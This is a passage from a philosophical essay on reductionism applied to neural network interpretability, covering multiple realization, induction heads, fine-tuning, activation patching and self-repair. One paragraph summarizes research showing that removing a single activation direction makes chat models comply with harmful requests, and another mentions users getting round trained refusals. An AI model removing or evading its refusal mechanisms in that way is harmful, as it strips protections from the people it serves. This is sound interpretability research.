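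A change of realizer during training can also change the capability. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorized its training problems and later solved them by adding angles. Both mechanisms gave the same answers to those problems, but a test with new problems would have revealed that the memorizing network couldn't add.

Shapiro makes a similar point about an experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see. Philosophers have cited this as an example of multiple realization, but the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the different mechanism had produced a somewhat different capability.

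### What counts as the same mechanism

Trott distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond: in their function, their position, when they develop, how they interact with other components, and their geometry. Asking whether two networks have the same heads, the same types of head, or the same algorithm is more useful for the argument against reduction, and the answers to these three questions often differ.

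| Comparison | Same heads or connections | Same types of component | Same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza networks | Not comparable | Both place numbers on circles | No for Zhong and colleagues, yes for McCracken and colleagues |
| One Pythia model during training | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Three billion-parameter models | Not comparable | Mostly, with different effects | Unclear |
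| Copying rare and common tokens | Only partly | Not tested separately | Apparently |
| Variants of one task | Only partly | Not tested separately | Probably not in a few cases |

If "same mechanism" means the same attention heads, multiple realization is very common but of little philosophical interest. Head 3 in one network has no special relation to head 3 in another. Even within a network, a function can move from one head to another without changing how the network performs the task. Such differences fail Polger and Shapiro's third condition.

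Types of head are more promising candidates for kinds. Xu cites work on successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday, and which researchers have found in several models. But researchers identify a successor head partly by what it does, so finding one in every model that can continue a sequence is less surprising. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, object to Bechtel and Mundale on similar grounds. If "prefrontal cortex" can apply to part of an artificial network because that part controls behaviour in the right way, then the brain area is a functional kind with many realizers, and the mental state would be identical to a brain state only in a very weak sense.

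If every network that performs modular addition uses an approximate remainder theorem, researchers could state a bridge law linking modular addition to that algorithm. The clock and the pizza would then be two realizers of the algorithm instead of two realizers of addition, so multiple realization would remain, but one level down.

This could still be progress. Patricia Churchland suggested that scientists might reduce psychology to an intermediate theory that describes what groups of neurons do, even if different physical structures do the same thing. A theory of algorithms in neural networks could play this role, provided that it contains generalizations of its own. McCracken and colleagues propose one such generalization, that in at least certain types of network, the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. This is more informative than the fact that networks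 that can add give correct sums.

When a capability has several realizers, evaluators can keep the label or divide it. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett describe both responses in the sciences of the mind and think that scientists choose between them based on which better serves their theories. Psychologists, for example, distinguish several types of memory. An evaluator could also distinguish clock addition from pizza addition, but this would be worthwhile only if it helped to predict something, such as which sums are vulnerable to small changes in the network. A single label loses little if the two methods always give the same answers and fail in the same conditions.

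### Why the implementation still matters

People sometimes infer from multiple realization that psychologists can ignore the brain. If the mind is like software, they reason, psychologists can study the program without studying the hardware. An evaluator could similarly argue that because many different circuits can add, circuits are irrelevant to what "addition" means and to which models can do it.

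McGrath and Russin think this confuses two kinds of autonomy. They agree that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. But methodological autonomy, the claim that scientists can and must study the mind without studying its implementation, doesn't follow from multiple realization. Whether the brain provides useful evidence about the mind depends on whether researchers can interpret it in psychological terms, however many other realizations are possible.

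They illustrate this with chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who knows the rules doesn't need to study the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from the pieces. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, they probably move in the same way. This clue would be missing from a game with coconuts, but it is still useful in a game with ordinary pieces.

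Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described. McGrath and Russin reply that this would make networks uninformative only if psychologists had already specified those processes completely. They haven't done so for concepts like executive function, so a network that implements such a process may show that the process differs from what they expected. Bechtel and Mundale infer from the usefulness of neuroscience that mental states are not multiply realized, but by the same reasoning, neuroscience could be useful even if they are.

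Most capability labels are at least as vague as "executive function". An evaluator who says that a model can reason hasn't specified exact rules for reasoning like the rules of chess, so evidence about circuits can help decide what the label should cover. Addition has exact rules, but the circuit still indicates which of several methods a model uses and where that method is likely to fail. McGrath and Russin don't claim to have shown that researchers must study the implementation, since there could be other reasons to work from behaviour alone, but they suggest that the success of deep learning may eventually support this stronger claim. Engineers built capable systems mostly by training larger networks, without first having a theory of how each ability works. If the abilities are too complicated to work out from behaviour, researchers may have to look inside the networks to find out what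 they are.

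## Functional reduction and local realizers in individual networks

Functional reductionists expect a capability to have different realizers in different networks. They count a property as reduced in one kind of system once they can explain what plays its role there, even if something else plays that role in other systems. David Lewis developed this approach from the 1960s, and Jaegwon Kim later turned it into a general model of reduction.

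### Kim's three steps

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, illustrates the model with the gene. To be a gene is to have some property, or be some mechanism, that transmits observable characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists discovered that DNA does this and worked out how. In Kim's view, they had then reduced the gene to DNA. In general, reducing a property E takes three steps:

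1. Define E by its causal role, as having some lower-level property that certain conditions cause and that has certain effects in turn.
2. Find the realizers of E, the properties that play this role in the systems under study.
3. Find a lower-level theory that explains how the realizers play it.

The definition is partly a matter of choice. Biologists know many causes and effects of genes and have to decide which ones define a gene and which are further facts about genes. Kim admits that this boundary is vague and shifts as scientists learn more. Finding the realizers and explaining how they work takes empirical research, and scientists usually do both at once.

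Kim's main complaint about Nagel's model is that it takes for granted what most needs explaining. Suppose that people feel pain when and only when certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, are active. Nagel's model can use this correlation as a bridge law, but the law doesn't explain why the activity produces pain rather than an itch. Even dualists who think that mind and body merely run in parallel could accept it. But if being in pain simply means being in a state that is caused by tissue damage and causes winces and groans, and C-fibre activity is such a state, the correlation needs no further explanation.

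The functional definition also allows stronger predictions than a correlation does. Someone with the definition and a good lower-level theory could work out whether a completely new system has the property, whereas a correlation supports predictions only about systems like those already observed. For AI, this would mean predicting a capability from a network's weights before anyone had tested the network for it.

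Kim doubted that anyone could define pain functionally, because how pain feels seems to be intrinsic to it. He had no such doubt about cognition. In 1999, he counted inference and reasoning among the capacities that engineers could design into a device, and arguably already had.

### Pain in humans and pain in Martians

In 1969, Lewis answered the argument from multiple realization with an analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The claims that there is only one winning lottery number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 conflict unless each week has its own winner, with 03 winning this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain can have one realizer in humans and another in octopuses. Physicists treat temperature the same way. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but the molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, so temperature there must be identified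 with something else. A vacuum can also have a temperature, though it contains no molecules.

If the identities are relative, we have to say what they are relative to. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis (1980) imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do, but whose state that plays the role of pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. He also imagined a madman who has the same brain state as other people in pain, but with different causes and effects. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain, so he proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain for the appropriate population. Ideally, this population includes us and the creature, is one in which the creature is not an exception, and is a natural kind such as a species. The Martian's population doesn't include us, and the madman is an exception in his, but each case meets the other criteria.

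For Lewis, the word "pain" refers to whatever state plays the role of pain, which is a brain state in humans and inflated feet in Martians. Other functionalists think that pain is the property of being in some state that plays this role, a property humans and Martians share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lewis's view filler-functionalism and the other view role-functionalism. Applied to AI, role-functionalism implies that two networks with different circuits can have exactly the same capability, while on Lewis's view the capability's name refers to a different circuit in each network.

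An AI counterpart of the madman would be a model that has been trained to refuse to do sums but has an intact addition circuit. On Lewis's account, the model could still have the capability, because the same circuit produces sums in the closely related models that make up its population. If we defined the capability by this model's own answers, we would have to say the model had lost it, which would be a bad mistake if users could easily get round the refusals.

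### The jade argument

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that multiple realization causes more trouble for psychology than for reductionists. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. If people examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but every piece was jadeite, they would have no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined together, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

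Philosophers call a generalization projectible if observing some instances gives us reason to expect the same of the next one. Kim argues that generalizations about mixed kinds can't be projectible, because confirmation would then be too easy. Every green emerald is an instance of "everything that is an emerald or a flamingo is green". If green emeralds confirmed this statement, they would also confirm its consequence that all flamingos are green.

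One could object that any kind can be split in this way, since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that the word "or" isn't the problem. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, so we can learn about one from the other.

Kim thinks that pain is like jade, which is really two different minerals. Psychologists might find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently. Kim's view rests on what he calls the causal inheritance principle, which says that when a realizer gives a system a property on some occasion, that instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of the realizer. When two attention heads enable a model to complete a sequence, for example, the capability isn't a cause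 of the output in addition to the heads.

The principle leads Kim to a dilemma much like Shapiro's about mousetraps. Realizers with the same causal powers hardly count as different realizers, and a property whose realizers have different powers is too mixed to appear in scientific laws. Kim concludes that we should either identify such a property with a disjunction of its realizers or stop regarding it as a property and keep only the concept. He thinks it is no longer a useful scientific kind in either case.

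The same could happen with addition. Suppose evaluators find that many models that add by combining helices are more often wrong by 10 than by 1. Each is an instance of the generalization "models that can add make errors of 10", but together they are poor evidence about a model that adds digit by digit. Evaluators couldn't rely on benchmark scores to tell the two kinds of model apart, because both might get 98%.

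### Completing a repeated sequence

The capability of completing a repeated sequence is a good test case for Kim's steps. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A then appears again, a model with this capability predicts B. Stated more exactly, the role is that when a text ends in A, and A has occurred exactly once before and was followed by B, the network's processing of the earlier pair causes B to have the highest logit. This definition refers only to tokens, logits and causes, so it hardly needs translating into the vocabulary of networks.

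In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism that plays this role in small transformers, and in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied it in a wider range of models. It consists of two attention heads. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head, in a later layer, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

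Suppose the text is "kettle lamp spoon kettle", with one token per word. The previous-token head marks "lamp" as coming after "kettle", "spoon" as after "lamp", and the second "kettle" as after "spoon". At the last position, the induction head then scores each position by how well it matches "came after 'kettle'". It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get the attention weights. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the weights are as follows.

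| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kettle | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | lamp | after "kettle" | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | spoon | after "lamp" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | kettle | after "spoon" | 0 | 0.7% |

The induction head copies tokens in proportion to these weights, so it mostly raises the logit of "lamp". The scores are invented, but they show why the mechanism needs both heads. Without the marks, every position would score 0 and get a weight of 25%, so the head would favour "kettle", which occurs twice, over "lamp". The order of the layers also matters, because the induction head can only use marks made in an earlier layer.

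This explanation satisfies Kim's third step and shows that the realizer is an arrangement of two heads, since neither head plays the role alone. Endicott has recently argued that functional reductions should include explanations of how a realizer's parts account for what it does. Even when a property is identical to its realizer, the identity doesn't explain how the parts work together.

Trott regards induction heads as particularly promising candidates for a mechanism that generalizes across models. Researchers have found them at similar relative depths in models of various sizes, and they develop in similar ways. But his own experiment with Pythia models covered only the previous-token half of the circuit. A single curve based on the logarithm of training steps explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention to the preceding token, across all the random seeds and model sizes.

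Despite this regularity, a head might attend to the previous token without any later head using the result. Researchers also dispute how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the broader ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. Reducing sequence completion would not settle this dispute, because in-context learning has a different functional role and may have other realizers.

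Finding one pair of heads that performs copying does not rule out others in the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of several redundant routes for copying in Pythia models. Kim's account can accommodate this because he allows a capability's realizer within a single system to be a disjunction, such as "this pair of heads or that one". If the pairs work in the same way, the disjunction is as harmless as "African or non-African emerald".

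### How local a reduction can be

Kim's local reductions use bridge laws restricted to one type of structure S: anything in S has the mental property M if and only if it has the physical property P. For sequence completion, S might be the Pythia models after the first few thousand steps of training, and P might be having a previous-token head whose output an induction head uses. A researcher can then derive generalizations about sequence completion within S, much as Nagel required, without claiming that they hold for other models.

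Some critics think that even a species is too broad for such laws, because brains differ between people and change with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists would hardly look for the neural basis of memory in humans if they expected everyone's to be different. He adds that if everyone's brain did work differently, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, though the research might not be worth doing because each result would apply to so few individuals.

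This worry is less serious for AI. Kim remarks that people are probably less alike than cars of the same model, but copies of a network are more alike than any two cars. A developer can run millions of copies of one checkpoint (the weights saved at a particular point in training), so a reduction that applies to a single checkpoint may still cover an enormous number of conversations. But developers keep changing the weights, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data.

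The best-known study of whether a realizer survives fine-tuning is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024). It examined entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box, in Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it. The versions trained on arithmetic were considerably better at the task. Prakash and colleagues found that the original model's circuit also performed the task in the fine-tuned models, and in much the same way, by tracking the position of the right object. When they moved activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, they found that the improvement came mainly from better handling of this positional information.

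This result may not be typical enough for researchers to treat a base model and everything fine-tuned from it as one structure type. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) used mathematical tasks that the original models did poorly, so fine-tuning had more to add. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed substantially. The two results are compatible, since fine-tuning may preserve a mechanism that already works and rearrange one that doesn't. Researchers should therefore recheck a circuit finding before applying it to a fine-tuned model, particularly if the model's performance on the task has improved a lot.

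One could also restrict a reduction to one kind of input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the context for a local identity can be as narrow as particular conditions within one individual. This may be necessary when different circuits handle different versions of a task. But if S is "networks and prompts for which this circuit produces the right answer", the bridge law is true by definition and predicts nothing. Researchers can avoid this by specifying the models and prompts before they look for the circuit. Lewis's preference for natural kinds also stops people from choosing a population just to make an identity true.

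### Roles for vague labels

Sequence completion is unusually easy to define. Trott observes that the function of an induction head is closely tied to tokens, which language models operate on, and that researchers didn't start from an abstract human concept. "Reasoning" is such a concept, and evaluators disagree on its role. One might require a model to draw valid conclusions from premises. Another might also require it to notice when a premise is missing, or to solve unfamiliar problems. Each role could have a different realizer, and some might have none.

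Scientists can choose a definition partly on the basis of what they know, and revise it. Kim would not expect them to find the right one by analysing the word alone. Biologists studied heredity before they had an agreed definition of the gene. An evaluator could likewise define several narrow roles, such as applying a stated rule to a new case, and look for the realizer of each. This seems sensible, though it would reduce only the narrow capabilities and leave open whether "reasoning" names anything beyond them.

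Evaluators could also define reasoning by its relations to other capabilities, as in a nomological network. Kim notes that if a whole psychological theory defines mental states all at once, humans and Martians can't share any mental state unless the whole theory is true of both. Similarly, if the definition says that reasoning improves with working memory, a model that does very well on reasoning tasks despite a poor working memory wouldn't count as reasoning. Lewis's suggestion that something can satisfy a theory nearly enough would soften this result, but evaluators would have to decide which relations a model may lack.

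Another problem is that Kim wants the role to specify causes and effects in lower-level terms, and "draws a valid conclusion" doesn't describe activations or logits. Countless texts can express the same conclusion. Some philosophers think it may be impossible in practice to specify such roles using the lower-level theory alone. For short problems with fixed answers, evaluators avoid the difficulty by listing the acceptable outputs, but nobody could write such a list for every valid argument in English.

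### Whether bridge principles return

Ausonio Marras and several other philosophers have argued that functional reduction needs bridge principles after all. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom agree in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, and locate these principles in the second step. The definition of a gene mentions inheritance and blossom colour, while molecular biologists describe base sequences and protein synthesis. Someone has to connect the effects described in these two vocabularies before anyone can say that a stretch of DNA plays the gene's role.

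As Richardson said of Nagel's own model, the connection need only run in one direction. Esfeld and colleagues write it as ∀x(P₁x → Fx), so everything with the molecular property P₁ also has the functional property F. Other realizers can have their own principles, such as ∀x(P₂x → Fx). These principles are enough to explain why a particular system has F, but not to derive the general laws about F.

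The objection seems correct, but its force is limited. Even the explanation of sequence completion depends on interpretation, since "after kettle" is a researcher's name for a list of numbers, and the evidence for that name is how later heads use the list. But Kim's complaint was about bridge laws that nobody can explain. Once the role is defined, the arrangement of heads explains why any network that has it, and in which nothing else interferes, completes repeated sequences. A bare correlation between a circuit and a test score would not explain why the circuit produces the capability.

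### Comparing models after a local reduction

Evaluators mostly use capability labels to compare models, and local reduction seems to make this impossible. If "addition" becomes "addition in Llama" and "addition in Claude", putting both models in one column of a leaderboard looks like a mistake. Esfeld and colleagues raise this objection against Lewis and Kim. They point out that "pain in humans" is a hybrid concept, which psychologists can't form from psychological terms alone because it depends on a grouping by physical structure. Psychologists who replace "pain" with such concepts can no longer describe what humans and octopuses in pain have in common.

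Kim considered a version of this objection from Ned Block, who asked what makes the pains of dogs and people all pains. Kim answered that they share a role, since each is a state with the same pattern of causes and effects, and that functionalists, who don't think mental states have an inner essence, can't reasonably demand more. A shared role is enough for a leaderboard, because an evaluator can compare how reliably two models give correct sums without assuming that they do it in the same way.

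However, Kim regards the shared role only as a concept, like the criteria of colour and hardness by which people recognize jade. We can use it to decide when the word applies, but not to make further predictions. Esfeld and colleagues think this concedes too much. Classical geneticists made many successful predictions about genes without distinguishing between their molecular realizers, which would be surprising if "gene" were just a convenient word. Esfeld and colleagues explain this success by natural selection. In a given environment, selection often favours a gene for its effects regardless of its exact molecular structure, so different molecules come to have similar effects.

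Training may do something similar for networks. Jadeite and nephrite were not selected for being green, but training adjusts every network to produce certain outputs, whatever mechanism produces them. Generalizations about those outputs could therefore hold across different circuits, at least for inputs like those in training. Circuits are more likely to differ on unusual inputs, where training exerts less pressure. If so, Kim's argument applies mainly to predictions about unfamiliar conditions, which are often the ones evaluators care about most.

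Esfeld and colleagues propose keeping the general label F and adding functional subtypes to it. They argue that if two realizers produce the same effects by different mechanisms, the difference must show in some circumstances. Scientists can use these circumstances to define subtypes F₁ and F₂ in the vocabulary of the higher-level theory. Each subtype matches one realizer, so its laws can be derived from the lower-level theory. Ignoring the side effects that distinguish F₁ from F₂ leads back to F, which both subtypes contain. In genetics, the subtypes could be genes with different reaction norms, meaning that their expected contributions to fitness vary differently across environments.

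Suppose two networks both complete repeated sequences, and an evaluator gives them "kettle lamp spoon kettle chair kettle". The functional role doesn't specify an answer, because two words have followed "kettle". One network rates "lamp" and "chair" as equally likely, while the other strongly prefers "chair", the more recent. If these preferences reflect different mechanisms, the evaluator can define two subtypes of sequence completion without mentioning attention heads and still count both networks as having the capability. The equivalent of a reaction norm would be a model's pattern of scores across many kinds of prompt, which is more informative than an average.

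This proposal suits evaluators better than labels relativized to model families, because evaluators can assign a new model to a subtype by testing it. But it assumes that any difference in mechanism changes behavior in some circumstances, which is doubtful for networks with a limited set of inputs. A network that stores a lookup table and one that adds angles could give the same answer to every sum modulo 113. Esfeld and colleagues could reply that the relevant circumstances include damage to the network. Small random changes to the weights would probably cause different errors in the two networks, and an evaluator can describe those errors in arithmetical terms. Both subtypes would then be defined as adding, but with different errors when damaged, and no ordinary benchmark would distinguish them.

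## Bickle's ruthless reductionism and intervention experiments

Damaging two networks may be the only way to tell that they add numbers by different methods. John Bickle gives such experiments a much larger role. In 1998 he restated new wave reductionism in terms of sets, but he then stopped treating reduction as a relation between theories. In 2003 he proposed what he calls ruthless reductionism. On this account, scientists reduce a cognitive function when they intervene on cells or molecules and track the effects on behaviour with tests that their field accepts.

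### From theories to experiments

Bickle changed his mind partly because philosophers of mechanism doubted that neurobiologists produce theories complete enough to derive anything from. A biologist usually wants to know what a protein does in the narrow range of conditions inside a cell, and has no general account of what it would do elsewhere. Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, accepts that theories may reduce to one another after long development, but finds little sign of this in present-day laboratories. Theories help neuroscientists decide which molecule to alter and which test to use, but the reduction itself connects a mechanism with performance on the test.

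He reached this view by a method he calls metascience. He reads the landmark papers of a field whose members consider themselves reductionists and describes what these scientists do, without first deciding what a reduction has to be. His main example is molecular and cellular cognition, which began in the early 1990s, when researchers first altered single genes in mice and tested the animals' memory.

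Ruthless reductionism is attractive for AI because it requires only a behavioural test at the upper level, and evaluators have many of those. Nagel, Schaffner and the new wave reductionists all required a theory at that level, and a list of capability labels may not be one. Ruthless reductionism is also close to what most circuit researchers already do.

### Mice without CREB

Bickle's favourite example is consolidation, the process that turns a short-term memory into a lasting one. Drug experiments had shown that animals need to make new proteins to form long-term memories but not short-term ones. Researchers suspected that the protein CREB was involved because it helps switch genes on. They proposed the following pathway in mammals, simplified here.

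1. Signals from other neurons raise the level of a small molecule called cAMP inside a neuron.
2. The cAMP releases the active part of an enzyme called PKA.
3. PKA, working through other enzymes, activates CREB in the cell's nucleus.
4. CREB switches on genes, and the resulting proteins keep the neuron's connections strong for longer.

If this is right, mice without working CREB should learn normally and remember briefly, then forget. Kogan, Frankland and Silva (2000) tested this in *Long-term memory underlying hippocampus-dependent social recognition in mice*. Mice spend less time investigating a mouse they have already met, so a drop in investigation time indicates recognition. Mice that lacked two forms of CREB, alpha and delta, recognized a juvenile after 30 minutes but not after 24 hours. The 30-minute result is an important control because mice that couldn't smell the juvenile, or took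 no interest in it, would have failed both times.

*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) reports the same pattern in tests of these mutants' ability to remember objects and avoid a food that had made them ill. In 1997 Ted Abel and colleagues had interfered with an earlier step in the pathway by breeding mice whose forebrains made too much of the part of PKA that keeps it inactive. The mice received a shock in an unfamiliar cage just after hearing a tone. An hour later they froze in the cage as much as normal mice did, but after 24 hours they froze less than half as much. Their fear of the tone was normal both times, so they had not simply become less fearful or less able to learn. Memory of the tone depends on the amygdala, where the added gene was less active.

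Bickle concludes that these experiments reduced memory consolidation to a molecular pathway. He also makes the stronger claim that descriptions at levels between molecules and behaviour, such as brain circuits or information processing, have only a heuristic role, in that they may help scientists find the right molecules. Once scientists know the molecules, he thinks, they can explain the behaviour directly from them, together with the anatomy that connects neurons to muscles. Bickle denies that this eliminates circuits. He accepts that they exist and may help explain other things, but he thinks scientists don't need them to explain the behaviour that these experiments measured.

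### Converging evidence

In 2014, Silva, Anthony Landreth and Bickle described what researchers need to claim a causal connection between a molecule and a behaviour. They distinguished experiments that reduce the molecule's activity (negative manipulation), experiments that increase it (positive manipulation), and observations without intervention. Researchers then have to integrate the results with each other and with what they already know. A claim becomes stronger as different kinds of experiment support it, and a single knock-out experiment is not enough to establish the connection.

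Research on CREB includes good examples of the other kinds of evidence. Sheena Josselyn, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues used a virus to add CREB to about 15% of the neurons in part of the mouse amygdala. A memory of a frightening tone normally recruits about 25% of these neurons. If CREB made no difference to which neurons became part of the memory, just under 4% of all the neurons (0.15 × 0.25) should have had extra CREB and been part of the memory. But neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to be active when the mice remembered the tone, and neurons with a defective form of CREB were one-twelfth as likely. In a later experiment, the team killed the neurons with extra CREB after the mice had learned to fear the tone, and the fear disappeared. Killing a similar proportion of neurons at random had no effect.

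### The same experiments on networks

Silva, Landreth and Bickle wrote about neuroscience, but interpretability researchers have a counterpart for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | In mice | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Recording which neurons are active during recall | Recording activations on chosen prompts |
| Negative manipulation | Deleting the gene for a protein | Ablating an attention head |
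| Positive manipulation | Adding copies of the gene | Steering, or adding a chosen pattern to the activations |
| Integration | Agreement with biochemistry and other memory tests | Agreement with the weights, other prompts and other models |

Activation patching can be a negative or a positive manipulation. Suppose a network completes a sentence correctly but fails on a scrambled version. Copying an attention head's activation from the scrambled run into the successful one tests whether the network needs what the head normally contributes. Copying it the other way tests whether that contribution is enough to restore the correct answer. Neuroscientists have no exact equivalent, because they would have to put a neuron in the state it would have had if the mouse had met a different juvenile.

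Research on refusal provides one of the best examples of converging evidence in language models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single direction, a fixed pattern across many activations, that distinguished the two. Removing the direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The evidence therefore includes observation and both kinds of manipulation.

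By Bickle's standard, this looks like a reduction of refusal to a direction. But a year later, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported that a model can have several independent directions with similar effects. The original interventions had still worked, but they had probably identified only part of what controls refusal. A successful pair of positive and negative manipulations can show that a factor contributes to a behavior without ruling out other factors.

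In some ways networks suit Bickle's method better than mice do. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an intervention, which avoids the differences found even between littermates. Feedback is also less of a problem. In a brain, inhibiting one neuron may change the activity of others that feed back to it, and activity can then oscillate instead of simply rising or falling. When a transformer computes a single token, information passes only forward through the layers, so the effect of an intervention can't return to the altered component until the model has written the token and reads it as part of the text.

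### Compensation and self-repair

Günther Schütz's laboratory, which was studying the liver, created the CREB mutants. His group found that mice without the two main forms of CREB made more of a closely related protein, CREM, which can perform some of the same functions. The mice in the memory experiments had therefore developed with too little CREB and too much CREM. The extra CREM might have compensated for some of the missing CREB, in which case CREB matters more for memory than the experiments suggest. But some forms of CREM switch genes off, so the excess could also have caused some of the forgetting. Other researchers have not always found that the mutants have trouble learning a water maze.

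Wang and colleagues found something similar when they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. These three heads copy the right name to the output, but without them the average logit gap between the two names fell by only about 5%, or 0.18 from the original 3.56. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name in their place. A researcher who tracked only the network's answers would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

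Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2 small, some of it comes from a head that normally counteracts the name movers by lowering the logits of words that earlier layers already favour. Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers the right name's logit less. Callum McDougall and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task. This part of the repair is not really a backup, since no component takes over the lost function.

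In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models and measured self-repair on ordinary text. Self-repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it came from the last normalization step, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the network computes the logits. If removing a head shrinks the activations from a size of 10 to 9, the rescaling enlarges what remains by about 11%. Rushing and Nanda found that changes in this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

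Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random components, can't be the whole explanation for why networks learn to repair themselves. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model with seven billion parameters that had been trained without dropout.

The mice compensated as they developed, whereas a network compensates during a single calculation, without any change in its weights, which makes the problem easier to solve. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, measures a head's direct contribution and leaves out the response of later heads.

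Compensation therefore counts against Bickle's view of intermediate levels, though it is not a fatal objection to intervention experiments. His method tracks an intervention's effect on behaviour, which compensation hides. To interpret the result, researchers have to find out how the other heads responded. This makes knowledge of the circuit part of the evidence for the claim, not just an aid to discovering it.

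### The lowest level

Ruthless reductionists intervene at the lowest level their instruments allow. In the 1990s this meant genes and proteins, though nobody could alter a specific molecule in a particular neuron at a set time. In an artificial neural network, anyone with a copy of it can change any weight by any amount, so the lowest level seems to be the individual weight.

In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text and lowered its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks to chance. The weight produces one extremely large activation that later layers depend on. If altering a component and tracking the behaviour were enough for a reduction, this experiment would have reduced translation, arithmetic and everything else the model can do to that one weight.

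Bickle would ask for controls, and the weight would fail them because removing it affects every task alike. But controls would leave researchers few single weights to study, since removing almost any other one from a large model makes no measurable difference. Although researchers could study smaller components, they mostly study attention heads, neurons and directions because these are large enough to have distinct effects.

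Researchers can design a network to make its individual connections easier to study. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as many components as they could without losing performance. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

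One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the output. Gao and colleagues checked that this circuit worked when they removed the rest of the network, and that the network failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

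They also found that one network estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the network close too few brackets, and the network did make this mistake. The result fits ruthless reductionism well, because an account of particular connections predicted a new error in behaviour.

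However, the results don't show that ordinary networks have such circuits. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with similar abilities, and the sparse networks they studied were far smaller than current language models. The researchers' explanation also depends on descriptions such as "responds to any quotation mark". The weights alone determine the same outputs, but without those descriptions no one could have used them to guess that long lists would cause trouble.

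Weights may not be the lowest level. They are numbers stored in a computer's memory, and engineers can intervene on the transistors that hold them. Hardly anyone would look to the transistors to explain how a network adds numbers, because a different chip running the same weights gives almost exactly the same answers. This is a good reason to stop at the weights, but it is a reason about explanation and doesn't follow from Bickle's rule of going as low as the instruments allow.

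### Lesions in a microprocessor

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and recorded which games still started.

Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling the rest stopped only one or two. A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* would be part of some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that happened to be essential to that game and not to the others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might think it was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Observation without interference was also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely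 followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

Silva, Landreth and Bickle's criteria would do better than lesions alone. A positive manipulation should increase or trigger the behaviour, but forcing a transistor to stay on would not make the processor play *Donkey Kong*. Researchers who applied all the criteria would rightly reject the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor, but they still wouldn't know how the processor works.

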